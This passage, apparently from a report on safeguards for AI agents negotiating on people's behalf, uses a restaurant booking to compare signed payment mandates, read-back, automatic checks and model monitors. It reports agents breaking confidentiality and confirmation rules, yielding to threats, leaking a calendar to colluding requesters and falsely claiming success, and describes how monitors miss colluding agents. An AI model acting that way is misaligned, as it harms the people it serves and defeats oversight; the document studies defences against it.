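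These protections work best against actions that Ana never wanted, such as a purchase she didn't ask for. She did want this dinner, so she will probably approve it. The audit trail could show her that Muse sent a question about nuts and received a reply, but she would have to open it and read the reply to find out that nobody had answered the question. Sharing health information is on OpenAI's list, so a dot might ask Ana before telling the restaurant about the allergy. The request is reasonable, but she won't learn from it whether the kitchen can handle the allergy.

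### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a more formal way to record what a person has approved. Google published the first version in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance says a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point for its own specifications.

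AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed documents that authorise a purchase. Anyone who checks the signature can tell whether somebody has changed the document since. If Ana is available to approve the deposit, the process in AP2's *Flow Examples* would run like this:

1. Ana's agent and the restaurant settle the order. The restaurant signs a checkout, which sets out what it is selling and the price.
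2. Ana's agent drafts a checkout mandate, which authorises the purchase, and a payment mandate, which authorises the payment. A code calculated from the restaurant's signed checkout links both to that exact order.
3. A "trusted surface" displays the drafts to Ana. She proves who she is, for instance with a fingerprint, and gives her consent.
4. The trusted surface signs both mandates with Ana's key. In one variant, it uses a key belonging to the company that provides her agent.
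5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The restaurant compares the checkout mandate with the current order and starts the payment.
6. The restaurant and its payment processor send back signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the trusted surface from using a language model. This rule is valuable because it prevents Ana's agent from describing the order to her in its own words when she signs. The payment mandate must also contain a specific amount, so if the restaurant wants a deposit of £15 a head, Ana will see £90 on the screen even if her agent got the deposit wrong.

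If Ana won't be there, she signs "open" mandates in advance. These contain limits instead of a finished order, and only her agent can use them. Her agent later signs the finished order with its own key, and the other parties check that it falls within her limits. If the restaurant or the card company can't tell whether it does, either can return an error that brings Ana back to approve the order herself.

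The limits can be sensitive. In an example from version 0.1 of AP2, a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, and the seller receives her signed instructions before it offers her any seats. A seller that knows a buyer's budget has less reason to offer the cheapest tickets. Version 0.2 reduces this problem by requiring the agent to disclose only the limits the other party needs for its check.

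Signatures prove that Ana approved something, but not that she understood it or wanted it. Version 0.1 lists this case in a table of possible disputes as "Mispick, Approved by User". A shopping agent selects blue shoes instead of red, the user approves the order without noticing, and every signature is valid. Ana's friend's nut allergy could be missed in the same way. If the restaurant signs a checkout for a table for six and the set menu, without a promise about nuts, Ana can sign it, pay and receive two valid receipts for a dinner her friend can't eat.

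Open mandates can make a misunderstanding harder to spot later. Suppose Ana's agent misreads "04/05" as 5 April and drafts a mandate for that date, and Ana approves it in a hurry. Every later check then compares the booking with 5 April, so the wrong date passes. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) built a test version of AP2 and found that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user intended if someone has manipulated the agent beforehand. Signatures protect the terms only after signing, so they don't catch an earlier honest mistake either.

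A signature may even leave Ana worse off in a dispute. For the blue shoes, the key evidence in AP2's table is the order for the wrong item, signed by the user. Payment networks set their own rules on who pays, so Ana wouldn't necessarily lose, but a merchant could fairly point out that she had approved the order. If she approves her hundredth request without reading it, the record will look the same as if she had read every line.

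### Read-back

Pilots and hospital staff use a simpler method, called read-back, to catch misunderstandings. When an air traffic controller gives a pilot a new altitude, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for mistakes. This works because the person who gave the instruction still knows what it was.

Barenfanger and colleagues tested read-back on 822 phone calls from hospital laboratories (*Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, 2004). Laboratory staff asked the person on the other end to repeat the message and found errors in 29 calls, or 3.5%. Without the read-back, those errors could have ended up in patients' notes.

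Read-back takes time, though. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* surveyed 92 staff at one hospital. Doctors and nurses generally agreed that read-back reduces errors, but they rated lack of time among the biggest obstacles to it. Nurses were the most enthusiastic about read-back and also the most concerned about time. The survey measured opinions, so it is weaker evidence than the laboratory calls, but it suggests that people can believe in read-back and still skip it when they are busy.

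Ana's agent could read her request back before it contacts any restaurants: "Friday 11 December, six people, one with a nut allergy, so the kitchen must avoid traces. Deposit up to £20 a head." Ana would then notice if the agent had the wrong week or had turned the allergy into a preference. Similarly, if the user would be absent at the time of purchase, AP2 version 0.1 required the agent to repeat back what it thought it should buy and get the user's approval.

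The agent should read the request back in a different form. Ana will say yes to "04/05", because that is what she wrote, but she will see the mistake if the agent writes "Monday 5 April". For a booking, this check at the start may do more good than several approvals later, because Ana has just made the request and remembers what she meant. It can't catch later errors, such as the restaurant's misunderstanding of the deposit.

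### When a report goes unread or the other side hears nothing

Some people will never read the reports. If Ana opens 70% of them before the cancellation deadline and notices 80% of the errors in those she opens, she will catch 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of all the errors in the reports. More detail might help her notice more errors, but she might open fewer reports if they were longer, so each report should start with the open questions.

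Ana's harness also needs a rule for when she doesn't reply. An ordinary booking within her limits can stand, since she asked for it and would be annoyed to lose it. But her agent can't settle the question about traces of nuts from her silence, so it should keep asking the restaurant. If it gets no clear answer before free cancellation ends, it should phone her or cancel the booking.

Ana may also read the report and object without anything changing. If she tells her agent to cancel and it thanks her without contacting the restaurant, the owner holds a table for six and may keep the deposit. If she asks for 8 o'clock instead, the restaurant's agent may reply "No problem!" and leave the diary at 7.30. Any change must therefore be confirmed in the diary, like the original booking.

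The restaurant's owner has the opposite problem, because a busy restaurant might take 80 bookings a day and nobody there will read 80 reports. Most bookings follow the house rules, so the owner needs to hear only about the exceptions, such as a deposit the agent waived or a promise it had no authority to make. Some exceptions shouldn't wait for a daily summary. The restaurant's harness should send the question about traces of nuts to the chef as soon as it arrives, while he can still say no.

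## Safeguards that do not rely on the agents noticing

Ana can catch a mistake only if she reads what her agent sends her, and the agents often miss visible mistakes. Other safeguards rely on software or an outside body to catch them. The table sorts these safeguards by who or what has to detect the mistake. The "channel" is the software that carries the agents' messages and writes their records.

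| Who has to detect the fault | Example | Can catch | Can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | An instruction to question odd claims | An impossible date, an evasive answer about nuts | Its own wrong beliefs, and errors the other agent shares |
| The channel | A rule that compares two records | 7.30 in one record and 8.30 in the other, a payment over the limit, endless thanks | Two matching records that are both wrong |
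| An outside monitor | A third model that reads the conversation | An unanswered question, an agent that has changed sides | Facts missing from the conversation, and errors it shares with the agents |
| The principal | Approval before payment | The wrong week | A promise that her agent misreports |
| An institution, after the event | Signed records and suspensions | Lies, and patterns across many bookings | Anything in time to save this dinner |

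Most of the remedies described so far fit into this table. Stopping rules and reconciliation belong to the channel, while structured responses and a change of model still depend on an agent. A rule in the channel runs every time, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, but it covers only the faults its author thought of.

### The five-layer social harness

The social harness that Chugh and colleagues propose is an ambitious design for such a channel. It has five layers, and each one relies on those below it:

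1. **Verified identity.** Each harness signs its outgoing messages. The restaurant can then check that a message came from Ana's agent and that the agent acts for Ana, so a stranger can't cancel her table in her name.
2. **Ordered group communication.** Agents get standard operations for groups, such as "gather", which collects an answer from every member, and "multicast", which sends one message to all of them in the same order.
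3. **Message filters.** Software checks that an incoming message has the right form. A separate model, isolated from the agent, then judges whether the sender has the authority to say it.
4. **Shared rules.** The parties adopt a protocol for the task, which settles who may speak next, what about, and when to stop. For a meeting, it would also settle how many people must attend and who may postpone.
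5. **Institutions.** Each agent keeps a signed record of the conversation that nobody can alter unnoticed. An investigator can inspect these records and withdraw an offender's access, and the other agents' filters then block it.

The first two layers should make some failures impossible. The filters and shared rules should expose bad messages as they arrive, and the institutions deal with whatever gets through.

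The second layer has to do more than put messages in order, because discarding a late reply doesn't undo actions the agent may have taken while its model was writing, such as booking a table or deleting an appointment. The researchers therefore suggest that the harness should run a model only after the group has settled who speaks next. The harness would also have to guarantee every agent a turn eventually, or a malicious agent could keep the others silent.

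In one of their experiments, a student's agent pressed the professor's agent to drop an earlier commitment, sometimes by threatening to report the professor for discrimination. The professor's agent gave in during 30% of runs when all the agents used GPT-5.4 and 10% when one used Claude Opus 4.8. A filter could stop threatening messages before they reach a model known to give in to them.

In the other experiment, five students' agents each asked when the professor was free on a different weekday, and an adversary combined the answers into a calendar for the whole week. The professor's agent disclosed free times and named the events on the calendar in every run. A filter could have removed the event names, but each request looked like an ordinary request for a meeting. Only someone who could inspect all the students' conversations would see that they were working together.

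Chugh and colleagues have tested only one layer of the harness, ordered group messaging. It reduced the number of messages, but some groups still failed to agree on a meeting. The other layers are proposals. The experiments are good evidence that the problems exist, but not that the harness would solve them.

### How an automatic check works

An automatic check compares two values before an action takes effect and blocks the action if they differ, so neither agent has to suspect an error. In their study of more than 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents' factual claims were checked only when the rules of the exchange required it.

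Their clearest example is the numerical-difference test described earlier, which blocked the release of a trained AI model until its output matched the expected output. The trainer's agent could rebuild the model and try again, but each round tested new positions in the output, so the agent couldn't pass by correcting only the numbers that had failed.

The sealed-bid auction, by contrast, makes one kind of dishonesty useless without detecting it. Each buyer's agent submits a bid, and the highest bid that a principal has authorised wins, regardless of what anyone has said. Some agents in these runs behaved deceptively, but they lost to honest agents that bid their maximum. The rule protected the result of the auction but did not stop agents from being deceptive in the conversation around it.

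A check can give the wrong answer if someone gives it a false value. In the dispute over the $428 parcel, the payments agent applied the refund policy correctly, but to a false postcode that the seller had supplied. Software that read the postcode from the seller's record would have ordered the refund. The carrier's record would be even safer, since the carrier has less reason to lie.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured how much the source of a value matters. In its simulations, a planning agent could pass a confidential file to a specialist inside its organisation or to one outside, who often offered a better result. Sending the file outside required approval or, in some cases, authorised removal of the confidential parts. With no rule, the agent broke this restriction in 46 of 384 episodes.

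One automatic guard checked the file's current label and missed 22 violations. All 22 occurred in scenarios where an ordinary change, such as relabelling the file, could make it appear safe to send. A second guard checked the original permission and let no violations through, although agents tried to break the rule in 51 episodes. In 44 of those episodes, the agent then finished the task by a permitted route. Software enforcing Ana's limit should likewise read the £20 figure from her own message, because a later summary may have changed it.

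A harness can also withhold a tool until the agent is allowed to use it. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested this on agents serving simulated airline customers. The airline's policy required an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, and the customers were told to push back the first time they were asked, with words like "just do it and stop asking". A standard agent using Claude Haiku 5.5 made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, and one using GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. When the harness offered the booking tools only after a "yes", neither model made a change without one.

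The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the harness and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". The test looked for keywords, so it would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a button instead. The violations by the standard agents are more useful. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

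The restriction also led the agent to give up on some tasks. The restricted Haiku agent completed seven fewer tasks than the standard one, which could be chance. But in 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, the restricted agent had transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then told the agent to explain that it needed a clear "yes" and to ask again. With that instruction, the restricted GPT-4.1 agent passed 22 tasks and the standard one 20.

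### The dinner with checks in place

Suppose Ana's booking has to pass four checks before it takes effect:

| Action | What the software compares | What it blocks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing the date | The weekday and the date | "Friday 12 December" | Friday 11 December, when Ana meant the 18th |
| Paying the deposit | The total and Ana's limit of 6 × £20 = £120 | £25 a head, or £150 | £20 a head, when the restaurant would have taken £10 |
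| Writing in the diary | The entry and the offer that both agents accepted | 8.30, when the offer was for 7.30 | A wrong time in the offer itself |
| Promising to avoid traces of nuts | The account that made the promise and a list of those allowed to make it | A promise from the restaurant's agent | A "yes" from a chef who missed the word "traces" |

Ana's harness can run the first two checks without the restaurant's help. The other two need help from the restaurant or the company that supplies its booking software. The check on the nut promise works only if the chef confirms the promise from an account the agent can't use. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, an engineer's agent declined to write the sign-off for its own build because a sign-off from the engineer "is worth nothing as a control". It was right, but the owner shouldn't have to depend on the restaurant's agent doing the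 same.

The software also has to return a reason when it blocks something. From "Kitchen approval missing", Ana's agent can tell that it needs to ask for the chef, while an error with no reason might lead it to send the same booking again. If the chef is off on Fridays and nobody else may answer, Ana could lose the table even though the kitchen would have handled her request safely. That is probably the right result for a serious allergy, but the restaurant would lose customers if it required the chef's approval for every dislike of mushrooms.

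### A third model as monitor

A simple comparison can't determine whether "Lovely, see you Friday!" answers a question about nuts. A third model acting as a monitor might, if it read the conversation before the booking took effect. But it would have only the information it was given, and the transcript doesn't show that the diary has the wrong time or that Ana meant another week. With both sides' files, the monitor could catch more errors, but it would also have access to Ana's limit and the lowest deposit the restaurant would accept. Neither side has much reason to trust the other's monitor with that information.

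These monitors did fairly poorly in experiments from 2026. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested how well five models could judge whether customer-service agents had done what they claimed. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would rate the false one more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. When the best judge flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 13% of the false successes. A simple program that had learned which words go with false success caught 72%, though half its alerts were false alarms.

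The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models might do better. The simple program's accuracy dropped sharply when it moved between airline and retail conversations. A restaurant would need to train it on examples of its own failed bookings.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested more recent judges on 1,240 customer-service conversations. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed ones. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of those, but it rejected 79% of the successful ones, partly because it applied a rule that the official score ignored. The rule was that agents shouldn't use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, and GPT-6 Sol cited it in almost a third of its rejections of one agent's successful conversations. It may have read the policy correctly, but a restaurant can't use an alarm that goes off for most successful bookings.

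Combining four judges helped on these conversations because their mistakes partly cancelled out. It helped less on programming tasks, where the judges tended to be wrong in the same direction. On those tasks, Li found that judges accepted failed work from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the less capable half. As agents improve, they may fail less often but in ways that are harder to spot.

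Even an accurate monitor can give mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If a share b of bookings are bad, and the monitor flags a share s of the bad bookings and a share f of the good ones, then the share of its alerts that are correct is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

*StepShield* (2026) reports a model that caught 95.4% of rogue agents' runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts were correct, because 8.1% of the runs were rogue. If only 1% of a restaurant's bookings were bad, the same error rates would make about 15% of alerts correct. With 80 bookings a day, the restaurant would get about five alerts, and on average fewer than one would be real. Staff would soon give the alerts as little attention as Ana gives her hundredth request for approval.

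The delay a monitor adds depends on when it runs. The judges in *From Confident Closing* took about four seconds per check, compared with roughly a millisecond for the simple program. Checking every message in a 30-message conversation with a judge would add two minutes, while checking once before the booking takes effect would add four seconds. The single check is usually better for a dinner, though it can't prevent Ana's agent from revealing her limit in the second message.

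A monitor may also miss the same errors as the agents. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing one from a different model family helps only a little. Using a different type of monitor doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for making decisions. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that monitoring greatly reduced attacks by a single compromised agent but gave no measurable protection against colluding agents.

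*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that isn't a model. It reads only the traces an agent leaves, such as error messages, and holds back the answer when something looks wrong. It held back a third of GPT-4o-mini's answers, which cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, but holding back a third at random would have cut it to about 37%. The monitor also missed commands that were valid but contained wrong values. In the restaurant's case, it might detect a failed diary command but miss a successful one that booked the wrong night.

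Letting the other side see the result may work better than any of these monitors. In *From Confident Closing*, false success made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the outcome. Only one set of tasks allowed this check, so something else about those tasks may explain the difference. Still, a restaurant could easily let Ana's harness read the diary entry for her own booking without revealing anybody's private limits.

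### Better models or rules in the channel?

Chugh and colleagues hold that the channel between agents needs rules however good the models become. Shekkizhar and colleagues broadly agree, saying that reliable results depend on rules when the principals' interests partly conflict. The opposing view is that these problems will mostly go away as models learn to manage conversations with each other.

One reason to use better models is that models already differ widely. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of agents with different information had to work out how to defuse a device together. Their success at grounding ranged from 6% to 100% depending on the model, so a skill that one model lacks can be routine for another. Agents can also recover from failure. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, pairs that had just claimed more than was available earned a positive score in the next round 83.3% of the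 time.

Clear instructions can also be enough. Abdullah X gave some agents a detailed rule and no automatic guard, and they never tried to send the file to the wrong place. A shorter version of the rule led to 27 violations in 384 episodes. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest changing the model, alone or with another fix, for most of their 20 kinds of failure.

These results have limits. Every model in *Sanzaru* scored below 50% on memory, which required agents to act on a change after the relevant information had disappeared from view. Ana gets only one Friday dinner, so agents doing better next time doesn't help her much. The detailed instructions in Abdullah X's experiment addressed the loophole it was designed to test, by stating that ordinary changes to a file don't remove its restrictions, but someone writing instructions for a new kind of booking won't know every loophole.

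Some evidence suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily better partners. In *CRAFT* (2026), several agents with partial information told another agent what to build. The most advanced models wrote better individual messages, but their teams made less progress, scoring 0.387 against 0.525 for the others. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some models withheld information from partners even though they lost nothing by sharing and were told to maximise the group's revenue. A small reward for sharing fixed this, while weaker models benefited more from an explicit protocol. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models defer to one another more because they give more persuasive reasons for their mistakes.

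Changing how agents communicate can help even if the models stay the same. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game for teams of two, one team won none of eight games in one setting. When its members could exchange messages before choosing their moves, it won five of eight. Eight games is a small sample, and most of these experiments involve agents with a common goal. The experiments show that agents can be good at a task but bad at working together, not that future models will fail to learn both.

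Chugh and colleagues' best argument holds however capable the models are. Ana can choose a good agent for herself but has no control over which one the restaurant uses, and the two principals will set up their models separately. Training her agent to stop after one "thank you" doesn't make the other agent stop. More capable models may also be better at lying. And if a false message would have the same words as a true one, even a model that reads well can't tell from the message whether the chef approved the promise.

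The two views are partly about different failures. Better models are more promising for phrases like "a £15 deposit", because nobody can write a rule for every ambiguous phrase, and a good agent will ask whether the price is per head. Rules are better where the right values are known and a mistake costs money. Sikaroudi's Haiku agent never broke the confirmation rule with cooperative customers but did under pressure, and a business can't assume its customers will always be patient. For Ana's booking, this suggests letting the agents talk freely and checking what they try to pay or record.

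### Delay, flexibility and control

Simple checks take almost no time and add little data. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) measured a check of a deadline and a budget at 0.45 microseconds, while a model takes between half a second and five seconds to reply. Adding the agreed terms made each message 54% longer, but that was only 525 bytes.

The more ambitious parts of the social harness would slow agents down. Filtering each incoming message through a second model adds model calls to every exchange, and taking turns lets only one agent speak at a time. Chugh and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks but haven't measured them. They suggest letting agents work at the same time when their actions are easy to reverse. Agents choosing a restaurant could work simultaneously while comparing menus, then take turns once one of them is about to pay a deposit.

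Strict rules also make unusual requests harder. Ana might offer to give the table back by 9 if the restaurant drops the deposit. A human manager could accept immediately, but the booking form may have no field for the offer. Chugh and colleagues would allow free text alongside the fixed steps, which keeps some flexibility. Free text also leaves room for pressure and false claims, so they want a filter to read it.

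Somebody also has to run any system the two sides share. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a layer that authorises each interaction, logs it and reviews the output before it leaves an organisation. Whoever operated such a layer for Meta, Google and OpenAI would see much of their customers' business. If one of the three ran it, the other two could reasonably fear that it would slow down or suspend their agents. A restaurant could have the same worry about a booking platform that also takes bookings for its rivals.

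An open standard could provide some safeguards without a central operator. Email works this way, and any program can follow its rules on automatic replies. Agents could likewise sign messages, number offers and mark the end of a conversation, with each side running its own software. But a standard can't make anyone comply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some popular agents already ignore robots.txt, the file that lists the pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. It also describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

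Enforcement therefore needs an institution that can suspend an agent, hear an appeal and reverse a mistake. An association of competitors might do this, much as payment companies agree on common rules. It would need protection against its largest members and a cheap way to handle small complaints, since no restaurant will pay for an investigation into one empty table. Chugh and colleagues do not specify who would write the rules or what the penalties would be. Without such an institution, signed records would still let the owner prove which agent promised the nut-free menu, but he would have to take the complaint to the company behind it himself.
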